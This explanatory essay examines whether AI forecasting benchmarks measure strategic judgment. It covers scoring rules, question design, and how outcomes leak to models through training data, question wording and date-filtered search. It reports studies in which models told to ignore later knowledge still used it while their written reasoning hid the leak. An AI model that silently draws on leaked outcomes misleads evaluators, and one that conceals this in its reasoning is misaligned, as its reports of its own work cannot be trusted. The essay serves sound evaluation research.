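# Forecasting real-world events as a test of an AI system's strategic judgment

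## What a forecasting score measures and what strategic judgment requires

Forecasting tests measure how well an AI system estimates the probability of future events. A tester asks the system a question, such as whether the governing party will lose the next election, records the probability it gives, and scores that probability once the outcome is known. Most systems that researchers test this way are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. The model cannot have memorised the answer, because the answer does not exist when the model responds, and few other tests of AI ability share that advantage.

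Strategic judgment is broader than forecasting skill. It is the ability to achieve one's aims when the result also depends on what others do. Negotiators, generals and company founders need it, as would an AI system acting on their behalf. Anyone using a forecasting score as evidence of strategic judgment has to know what the score includes and leaves out.

### One question from wording to resolution

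A forecasting question is about a future event and has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. A typical one is *Will a ceasefire announced or acknowledged by both Israel and Hamas be in effect ...?* (2025), which opened on 13 October on Good Judgment Open, a public site where volunteers post probabilities. A ceasefire had begun in Gaza three days earlier, and forecasters had to estimate the chance that it would be in force across the whole Gaza Strip at any point on 15 November.

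The rules specified the time zone and, more importantly, what would count as an end to the ceasefire. Somebody had to state explicitly that it was over; reports of violations were not enough. A forecaster who expected air strikes to continue could therefore still give a high probability of yes. When the question closed on 14 November, 173 people had made 477 forecasts, and the crowd forecast, which combines them, was 74% for yes. The site ruled that the answer was yes. Both this ruling and the time when it is made are called the question's resolution.

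Questions on other sites have much the same parts. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a background description, a resolution criterion, and dates for opening, closing and resolution. A question can resolve before its deadline. One example in the paper, whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023, resolved yes on 20 April.

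*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the forecasting task as estimating P(Z = 1 | Iₜ), where Z is 1 if the question resolves yes and Iₜ is the information available before the forecast time t, which is earlier than the resolution date τ. A forecast is admissible only if it uses no information outside Iₜ.

### Live forecasting and pastcasting

That condition is harder to meet with a language model than with a person. Leakage, or contamination, is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the model before it forecasts. A model's training cutoff, the stated end date of its training data, only partly protects against leakage. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) points out that cutoffs are usually estimates and that later stages of training can add newer facts.

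In live forecasting, the tester asks about events whose outcome nobody yet knows. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases 1,000 questions with "no known answer at the time of submission" for its benchmark, ForecastBench. The drawback is that the tester must wait for the outcomes before scoring the forecasts.

Pastcasting, also called backtesting, avoids the wait for events to resolve. The tester picks events that have already resolved and restricts the model to information from before the outcome, for instance by letting it search only news published up to a chosen date. This can produce thousands of scores in an afternoon, but the scores are unreliable if later information gets past the restriction.

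### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. On a yes/no question it is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% always scores 0.25. The crowd's 74% forecast on the Gaza ceasefire scored about 0.07, but it would have scored about 0.55 if the ceasefire had collapsed. A score on one question is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so testers average scores over many questions.

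The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best, in expectation, by stating its true belief. To see why, suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is p and reports f. The score it should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when f equals p. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, an exaggerated report of 0.9 has 0.25, and a claim of certainty has 0.30. Scoring by the absolute difference between f and o would reverse the incentive, because the honest report would then have an expected score of 0.42 and the claim of certainty only 0.30. Halawi and colleagues cite this kind of distortion as the reason to prefer a proper rule.

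### Calibration and refinement

Two skills, calibration and refinement, produce a good Brier score. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard definition, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time in the long run. Refinement is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

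*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows the difference with an artificial climate where it rains only on odd days. The first forecaster below knows the pattern. The second always states the base rate, the overall share of rainy days. The third knows the pattern but hedges.

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
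| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and the refinement score, both of which measure error, so lower is better. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when that probability was given. The refinement score is the variation in outcomes among days that received the same forecast. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same forecast every day, so it doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

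Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes. Calibration errors are also easy to correct afterwards. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, replacing each 70% with 40% removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement score unchanged. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is the wrong test of expertise, because expertise shows in how well a forecaster sorts cases. Likewise, if six ceasefires in ten last a month, a forecaster who says 60% every time is calibrated but does not help a mediator who needs to know which ones are about to fail.

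Some researchers split the Brier score into three terms. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a version in which the score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty is the score a "base rate judge" would get by always forecasting the base rate, so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. It is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.0475 when one in twenty does. A forecaster can therefore get a low Brier score just because the questions were easy.

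### Where the practice comes from

Forecasting tournaments began as a test of human judgment. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and set out to collect predictions he could check. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, stresses that the title refers to judgment, not forecasting, and that Tetlock used the predictions to test explanations that all sounded plausible.

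Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarise the study in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their ideology, qualifications or access to classified information. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and doubted themselves, predicted better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere, but even the foxes did only modestly better than chance.

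The US intelligence community then paid for a larger trial. Between 2011 and 2015 its research agency, IARPA, funded five university groups to compete on hundreds of geopolitical questions, with the Brier score deciding the winner. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, recount how the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's group, won in all four years using volunteers. Short training modules improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, and people who worked in teams beat people who worked alone. The project also put the most accurate 2% of each year's forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an estimate that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts with classified information by 25 or 30 percent. (In a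 prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.)

Scores from those years may not be directly comparable with newer ones, because the formula can differ. The IARPA tournament summed the squared error over every possible answer, so a forecast of 0.7 for an event that happened scored 0.18, twice the figure given above.

Computer scientists adopted the questions and human baseline from forecasting tournaments to test AI models. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 tournament questions in a dataset called Autocast and paired them with a news archive ordered by date, so that a model could read only news published before the outcome. Their best model answered 65% of true/false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing.

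Two years later Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched dated news, reasoned in writing and averaged several forecasts. It scored 0.179 on 914 questions published after the models' training cutoffs, compared with 0.208 for the best model without news and 0.149 for the human crowd. Both studies are now out of date. Harford reports that by October 2026 the best specialised AI forecasters were level with superforecasters on ForecastBench's index, although the two groups had answered different questions.

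### The four parts of strategic judgment

A diplomat trying to preserve a ceasefire needs anticipation to estimate whether it will hold and what each side is likely to do next. She also has to choose an action from those open to her. Both sides will respond to what she does, so she has to adapt to her opponents. For example, a guarantee that reassured one side in the first week may be something it exploits in the third. Lastly, she needs influence, the ability to use persuasion, offers or threats to get the parties to do what they otherwise would not.

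A forecasting question directly requires only anticipation, but *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an exact link between forecasting and action. In any decision under uncertainty, if the decision-maker chooses the action that would be best if the forecast were correct, the resulting loss is itself a proper scoring rule. Forecasts that score better under the rule that fits the decision therefore lead to better results. But the argument assumes that the decision-maker knows what each result is worth and picks the best action without error. It also assumes that the action affects only how well the decision-maker fares in the forecast state of the world, not the state itself, whereas the diplomat's action helps determine whether the ceasefire holds.

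Forecasting does draw on some understanding of how people react to one another. In the Cato Unbound essay, Gardner and Tetlock describe an Egyptian in Cairo in 2011 who wants to join a protest but is safe only if enough others join, so everyone's choice depends on what everyone else expects. Forecasting the size of that crowd requires thinking about these mutual expectations, but nobody in the square is reacting to the forecaster. A forecasting tournament never tests how someone handles an opponent who studies their habits. It is even further from testing the ability to influence events, because a forecaster who brought about the predicted event would invalidate the test.

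The claim to examine is that forecasting measures anticipation well and cleanly but barely measures the other three parts of strategic judgment. The first half is wrong if outcomes leak to the model, or if a model can score well from base rates without understanding the people involved. The second half is wrong if forecasting skill is so closely correlated with skill in acting that a test of one also measures the other.

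### The case for forecasting as a test

The forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs an ongoing comparison of AI systems called FutureEval, describes prediction as one of the few ways to "evaluate reasoning against reality". It calls the method "guaranteed leak-proof" because no one knows the answers when the models respond. This is true of live forecasting but not of pastcasting, where the events have already happened.

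The scoring is objective in that the rules are public before the event and no judge has to decide whether an answer sounds wise. Harford values this because experts and language models share "a talent for plausible self-justification". Metaculus adds that the test will not become too easy, as others have, because question writers can always ask about something more precise or further off. Its writers mostly ask about wars, elections, economies and technology rather than entertainment, because wrong probabilities in those areas have consequences. It argues that the results indicate how far to trust an AI system's assessment that a risk is small enough to ignore. Selected professional forecasters also answer around 100 of the questions in each tournament, which provides a demanding human standard for comparison.

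All of this strongly supports forecasting as a test of anticipation. Metaculus goes further, describing forecasting as "involved with" long-term planning, decision-making and understanding human motivations. That is true, but the connection is weak. Good planning requires forecasts, but someone can be a good forecaster without ever having had to make a plan. Xu and colleagues cite M6, a forecasting competition that also covered investment decisions, as a case that highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

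## Choosing questions that turn on other people's decisions

The questions in ForecastBench range from whether a French weather station will be warmer on a given date to whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties. Only the second involves strategy. A system's average score on such a mixture can improve without the system getting better at anticipating what people will do, so anyone who wants evidence of strategic judgment should check which questions were asked before interpreting the score.

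### Data series and forecasting platforms

Testers get most of their questions from two kinds of source. One is data series, such as a monthly count of riots, an economic indicator or a share price. A program fills in a template with a place, a date and the current value. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its recent 30-day average. Such questions take little effort to write and are easy to resolve. To answer them well, a forecaster needs to know the current value, how much it usually moves and in which direction, but doesn't need to know who is rioting or why. Xu and colleagues add that language models should be compared here with small statistical models built for data series, and that there is little evidence that language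 models do better.

The other source is forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people write questions about things they want to know. Many of these questions concern one-off events with no past data series to extrapolate, so the forecaster has to work out who could cause or prevent the event and what they want. A model can skip this reasoning if it has access to the platform's estimate and copies it. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

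*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared four forecasting agents (language models with search tools and a research procedure) with a baseline that used no language model and required no judgment. The baseline repeated the market price on platform questions and the historical frequency for each type of data-series question. On 400 ForecastBench questions, only Murphy's own agent clearly beat the baseline overall. It did clearly better on the data-series questions, but on the 200 platform questions, which contain most of the strategic content, its lead over the market price was small enough to be chance.

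ForecastBench gives the two kinds of question equal weight, so half of the evidence behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) comes from data series. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that the gap between what the benchmark tests and what decision-makers need is wider than its rankings suggest. Good Judgment has an interest in saying so because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair for the data-series half.

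### Generating questions automatically

Platforms supply too few good questions for precise scoring, because each question yields only one yes or no. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system that writes them in bulk. In autumn 2025 it produced 1,499 questions about events between 15 October and 31 December, in these steps:

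1. The researchers collected 2,500 texts as starting points: 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index. Without such texts, language models tend to propose vague or repetitive topics.
2. For each text, an agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, 14,073 in all. The search mattered because models working from memory asked about things like space missions that had already slipped to the following year.
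3. Another agent added definitions, dates, a time zone and a source for the answer. It also moved numerical thresholds to the point where the outcome was most uncertain.
4. Separate agents rated each question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether software could later find the answer. Only questions with the top mark on all three went through.
5. A final program removed duplicates.
6. In January 2026, three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. Where they disagreed, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

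An expert then checked 100 of the answers by hand and found two wrong outcomes and two questions that the system should have annulled because they had no valid answer. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 4.9% of the answers are wrong and that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% at Metaculus.

The sample is too small to show that the system writes more reliable questions than people do, since the 95% interval for the annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions also rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting. It is safer to conclude that the system is about as reliable as Metaculus than that it is better.

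The agents had trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, which matters particularly for strategic questions because governments take many decisions quietly. When asked whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, the Gemini agents relied on the absence of search results and got the answer wrong. A tester should therefore check such answers by hand, which took the researchers about 13 minutes per question.

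### Coding questions for strategic content

A tester can label each question by whether the outcome depends on a decision, who makes it, and whether they have to anticipate what others will do. Bosse and colleagues' question set covers the whole range. The number of strong solar flares depends on nobody's decision. Approval of an eye drug depends on regulators, who mainly weigh trial results. Whether Iran will withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on leaders who must think about how other governments would respond.

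Topic labels are a poor substitute for this coding. In the same set, the international security questions include one about whether Bulgaria will have received eight F-16 aircraft by the end of the year, which depends largely on delivery schedules. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) includes a table that lists 3,353 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's original question bank under security and defence. All but 133 of those were templates about conflict counts.

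Here is the scheme applied to four common questions, all of which depend on decisions.

| Question | Who decides? | Must they anticipate others? | What a high score on many such questions would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win the election? | Millions of voters | Rarely | Skill in reading polls and past results |
| Will the ceasefire last another month? | A few leaders on each side | Yes, each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other | Anticipation of strategic behaviour, if the score beats the usual survival rate of ceasefires |
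| Will the central bank cut its rate? | A small committee | Partly, since it considers how firms and markets will react | Skill in reading economic data and official statements |
| Will the share price be higher next month? | Thousands of traders | Yes, constantly | Very little |

Small changes in a question's wording can change its coding. Voters seldom have to outguess each other in an election, but whether Israel's parliament will dissolve itself and call an early election depends on party leaders who each have to guess what the others will do.

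Strategic content alone doesn't make a good question, as the share price example shows. Traders try to anticipate each other, but the price already reflects what they expect. Bosse and colleagues tried to exclude such questions because nobody should be expected to beat an efficient market consistently. Central bank decisions pose a milder version of this problem, since markets also put a price on the next rate change. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus mentions a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. So the tester also has to check whether a public number already gives a good answer.

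That leaves questions like the one about the ceasefire, and a tester needs dozens of them, about different conflicts, with some ceasefires that held and some that failed. Even then, an accurate model may have misread the leaders' incentives. Some existing question sets can help. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) lists one called UNBench, on votes in the UN Security Council, where states have to consider each other's vetoes. A set of 1,417 questions from FutureSearch, the company behind Bosse and colleagues' system, includes one on whether the Council would adopt a Gaza ceasefire resolution without an American veto. It also includes one on whether Pakistan would reach 35 polio cases, so testers need to label which questions are strategic before using the set. Two people should label them separately, before either has seen a score, because someone who knows the scores may be tempted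 to count the questions the model got right as strategic.

### Base rates and questions where nothing changes

On a set where 5% of the events happen, Merkle and Hartman's "base rate judge" says 5% every time. Its Brier score is 0.05² on the events that do not happen and 0.95² on those that do, which averages

0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475.

A forecaster who always states the base rate b gets a Brier score of b(1 − b) without reading a single question. When b is close to 0 or 1, that score looks much better than the human crowd's 0.149 in Halawi and colleagues' study.

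Such a set is easy to build by accident. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve to no. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

The remedy is to report the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 29% of questions resolved yes, so the baseline's Brier score is 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, removing 35% of that error. A forecaster that scored 0.040 on the set where 5% of questions resolved yes would have a much lower Brier score but would have removed only 16% of the baseline's error.

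*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) made this comparison on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On the more recent half, the baseline scored 0.216. Four older Claude models, given only the question text, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% less error. A forecasting agent with web search should do better. But three of the four models had stated training cutoffs after the test period began, so even this margin may overstate their forecasting ability.

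A single base rate for the whole set is also too easy to beat. A model will beat it if it has learned that most ceasefires last a month and most bills stall, even without understanding any particular ceasefire or bill. The baseline for a ceasefire question should be the survival rate of similar ceasefires, much as Murphy used a separate frequency for each type of data-series question.

The test should keep some rare events, because a surprise attack is what a strategist most needs to foresee, but it should score them separately. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the rest averages 0.125, where lower is better. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the even-odds questions, so it averages about 0.10. The combined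 score ranks the second forecaster higher, even though it couldn't tell which rare events would happen.

### Skewed topics and short horizons

Questions on forecasting platforms reflect what their users enjoy. Paleka and colleagues' table shows that 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions in ForecastBench's bank were about sport, and they note that Manifold, which uses play money, hosts questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?" The number of questions can also understate the interest in politics. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that political markets were 4% of the markets on Polymarket but over 36% of the trading volume. A random sample of markets would therefore contain very little politics.

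The mix of question topics affects a model's score. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, a far larger gap than any between the Claude models' overall scores. This is weak evidence that the model is good at geopolitics, because there were only 34 such questions and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on them. A tester who cares about strategy should set a quota for strategic questions before collecting any, and make it large enough to score those questions separately.

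Short horizons cause a different distortion. Paleka and colleagues point out that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones, and that pastcasting has only a few months of events to use because developers now release models soon after their training cutoffs. Bosse and colleagues' questions all closed within about ten weeks of the research for the forecasts. Karger and colleagues ask about data series up to ten years ahead, but their first comparison with people stopped at 180 days.

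Over a week, most ceasefires hold and most governments stay in office, so a forecast of no change is usually right. The parties also have little time to respond to each other. Over six months, one side can break a promise, the other can retaliate and a mediator can step in. Evaluators can ask the same question with several deadlines and report accuracy separately for each, to see whether the system stays accurate when the parties have time to react.

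### Many questions that hang on one event

In September 2024, a tester could have written hundreds of questions about American policy in 2025. Paleka and colleagues observe that many of the answers would have depended on who won the presidential election. A forecaster could have gambled by picking a winner and answering every question as if that candidate would win, instead of averaging over both results as an honest forecaster would.

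Suppose the election is an even contest between A and B, and each policy question has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes if A wins and one-third if B wins. The expected Brier scores are:

| Forecast on every question | If A wins | If B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (bets on A) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 (honest) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 (bets on B) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

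The honest forecaster has the best average score but, given enough questions, almost never comes first. Paleka and colleagues derive the same result for another scoring rule. When many systems compete on such a set, the top scorer has probably made a lucky bet, and adding more questions about the same election does not fix this.

Bosse and colleagues included 121 questions on Gaza diplomacy in their set. They compared random pairs within each topic and found only 2% "quite similar", but they compared the people and events in the questions, not whether the outcomes were correlated. The ceasefire of October 2025, for example, affected both hostage releases and aid deliveries. If the scores on n questions have an average correlation of r, they provide as much information about a forecaster's average score as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 121 Gaza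 questions would provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

The tester should therefore record the underlying event when coding each question, limit the number of questions per event, and calculate margins of error from the number of events. Paleka and colleagues also recommend several separate test periods. Each period needs its own forecast date as well as its own resolution date, so that any one election is still undecided in only one period.

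## Keeping the outcome out of the model's reach

Pastcasting covers several separate test periods faster than live forecasting does, and testers can repeat it. Once the questions in a live test have resolved, the next model has to answer different questions with different news available. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *OracleProto* that this makes it hard to tell whether a change in score comes from the model. In pastcasting, every model can answer the same questions from the same evidence, but the tester has to keep the outcomes from the model.

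An outcome can reach the model through its training data, through how the tester chose or worded the questions, or through the pages that a search returns, and blocking one of these routes leaves the others open.

### Training cutoffs that cannot be trusted

The usual protection against memorised outcomes is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff.

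Their example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then told it, in the standing instructions that come before a user's question, that its cutoff was November 2023. It now gave the right date, 15 November, and the right city, although officials had not announced the meeting until 8 November. The change shows that a model's statements about what information it has are a poor guide to its cutoff. It does not prove a leak, because the press had reported in October that a meeting was planned, and the model could have guessed the date.

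A model's standing instructions can also reveal the outcome. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly told a model with a knowledge cutoff of November 2024 that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025.

A model's training data on a subject can also end before its stated cutoff. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the training data of an open model, OLMo-2, for documents from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The documents stopped in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. A model's knowledge can therefore end at different dates for different subjects.

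The release date is a safer bound than the cutoff, since the weights of a released model normally stay the same. But using it means the tester loses every question that resolved between the two dates.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Some testers use questions from before the cutoff and tell the model to ignore whatever it learned later. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine models on 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments, telling the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of the questions, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model could have learned the answers in training. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

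It removed only 48% of their advantage on the older questions. Ordinary models' Brier scores were still 0.064 better on those questions than on newer ones. The scores of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were 0.086 better. The older questions were not much easier, judging by the early forecasts of Metaculus users, which were only 0.011 better on them. The researchers also followed two models quarter by quarter. GPT-5.1 got abruptly worse after its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so after its cutoff at the end of that year.

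Political questions, which matter most for strategic judgment, were among the worst affected. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes models memorize those outcomes more firmly. One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which it was supposed to treat as unknown.

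Few leaks are that visible. When the models reasoned in writing under the instruction, more than 98% of their reasoning contained no reference to later events. Reasoning models referred to later events slightly less often than ordinary models but had a larger gap. A tester therefore cannot rule out a leak by reading a model's explanation of its forecast.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

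Another common check is whether a model does worse on questions from after its cutoff. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 resolved questions and no search tool in *WORLDREASONER*. For each model, they then excluded every question that had opened before the model's stated cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy on all 120 | Questions excluded | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
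| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.3% | 2 | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 67.5% | 12 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 65.0% | 52 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69.2% | 65 | 52.7% |

GPT-5.4 looks like the best forecaster of the four when all 120 questions are counted, but it is level with the much older GPT-4o once the 65 excluded questions are removed. Its figures imply that it answered 54 of those 65 questions correctly (83%), compared with 29 of the other 55 (53%).

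Excluding these questions is a sensible precaution, but the fall in accuracy does not measure how much GPT-5.4 had memorised. A model also has better background knowledge of the months just before its cutoff than of later ones, which can improve its forecasts even when it has memorised no outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale after allowing for the crowd's forecasts.

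Steady scores do not prove that a test is clean either, because later questions that happen to suit the model can mask a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester cannot distinguish memorised outcomes from up-to-date background knowledge using pastcasting scores alone, however many there are. The tester also needs some outside reference.

### Measuring a leak

One such reference is the cutoff date itself, if the tester knows it accurately. Background knowledge should go stale gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date points to a leak. Another reference is a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. If both models' scores change by the same amount over the period, a leak is probably not the cause, provided the second model is good enough to benefit from recent background knowledge in the same way.

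To check these methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including artificial news reports related to forecasting questions, except that the reports stated the outcomes in only one copy's text. One report of the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. The error jumped at the right date only in the copy trained on the outcomes.

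Even partial knowledge of an outcome can improve a score a great deal. Suppose that a model's honest forecast is h, the outcome is o, and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − o), so the Brier score falls from (h − o)² to

(1 − w)²(h − o)².

When w is 0.5, the score falls by three quarters. For example, an honest forecast of 30% for an event that happened would score 0.49, but moving it halfway to the outcome gives 65% and a score of about 0.12. The gain is largest where the honest forecast was most wrong, so a leak can make a model look good at foreseeing surprises. In the experiment with the two copies, the formula fitted most questions but overstated the gain on the hardest ones.

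Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of a leak among leading models. When they compared GPT-5.5 with live forecasts by related OpenAI models, they found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. When they compared it with models from other companies, the jump was smaller and could be chance. They also separately tested five models with suspicious scores and found no significant leakage, but that test could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.10. This is a serious limit because only 0.03 separated Halawi and colleagues' system from the human crowd.

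Testers can also check directly whether a model remembers outcomes. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. They measured how often a model rated a quarter with strong growth above one with weak growth. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. Models whose training text ended too early to include most of the answers scored as high as 64%, because strong quarters cluster in certain periods. The right baseline is therefore a model that cannot know the answers, rather than chance. Six of seven modern models still beat such a baseline, so they remembered some of the outcomes.

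The researchers could not show that this memory improved actual growth forecasts, but 50 quarters were too few to detect a gain of a few percent. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* takes a related approach. It tests models on events that nobody could have predicted from the given information and treats success as evidence of a leak. It found such evidence when models picked election winners from candidates' biographies.

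### Questions that reveal their own answers

A model that doesn't know the outcome can sometimes deduce it from the fact that someone is asking. In 2021, a forecasting site could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a tester reuses the question in 2025 because it has resolved, the answer must be no, since a yes could not be confirmed before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

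Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' set and at least 10% of those in another set, PROPHET. One question in Halawi and colleagues' set was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could resolve by January 2024 only if the war had already begun. Strategic questions are especially likely to have this flaw, because people often ask whether a war will start or a leader will fall "before" some distant date. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. This excludes most questions with deadlines still in the future.

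Writing questions from news reports after the event causes more trouble, because newspapers rarely report what didn't happen. One question in Daily Oracle, which a language model wrote from daily news, is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, and a forecaster who knows the questions come from news reports can guess that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

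They also ran a test, which any tester can copy, to see whether the wording of the questions gives away the answers. They trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in a set and asked it to answer the later ones without any news. It got over 80% of Daily Oracle's yes/no questions right, compared with 55% for questions from Metaculus, where guessing would give 50%.

News-based questions also omit subjects that have stopped making news. In 2024, it would have been fair to ask about a company's revenue in autumn 2025, but if the company closed early that year, someone writing questions from later news probably wouldn't think to ask. Some researchers add altered copies of each question with the opposite answer, which balances the answers but leaves the questions oddly specific. It is better to write the questions before the events, as Bosse and colleagues did.

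### Search results from after the forecast date

Most forecasting agents search the web, and many testers rely on the search engine's date filter to keep later pages out. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they collected about 100 pages from Google with the filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then graded every page for information from after that date.

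For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained strong evidence about the outcome from after the filter date. For 41% and 55%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. These examples all come from searches that should have returned nothing from after 2021:

| How later information got in | Question | What the search returned |
|---|---|---|
| The page had changed since publication | Will North Korea launch another intercontinental missile before 2024? | A database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023 |
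| Newer links appeared beside an old article | The same question | A 2016 article with a snippet about a launch in December 2023 |
| The page carried a wrong date | Will another state join NATO before 2024? | A page "last updated" in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023 |
| An expected event was missing | Will there be a war between the US and Iran by 2024? | A timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 with no war in it |

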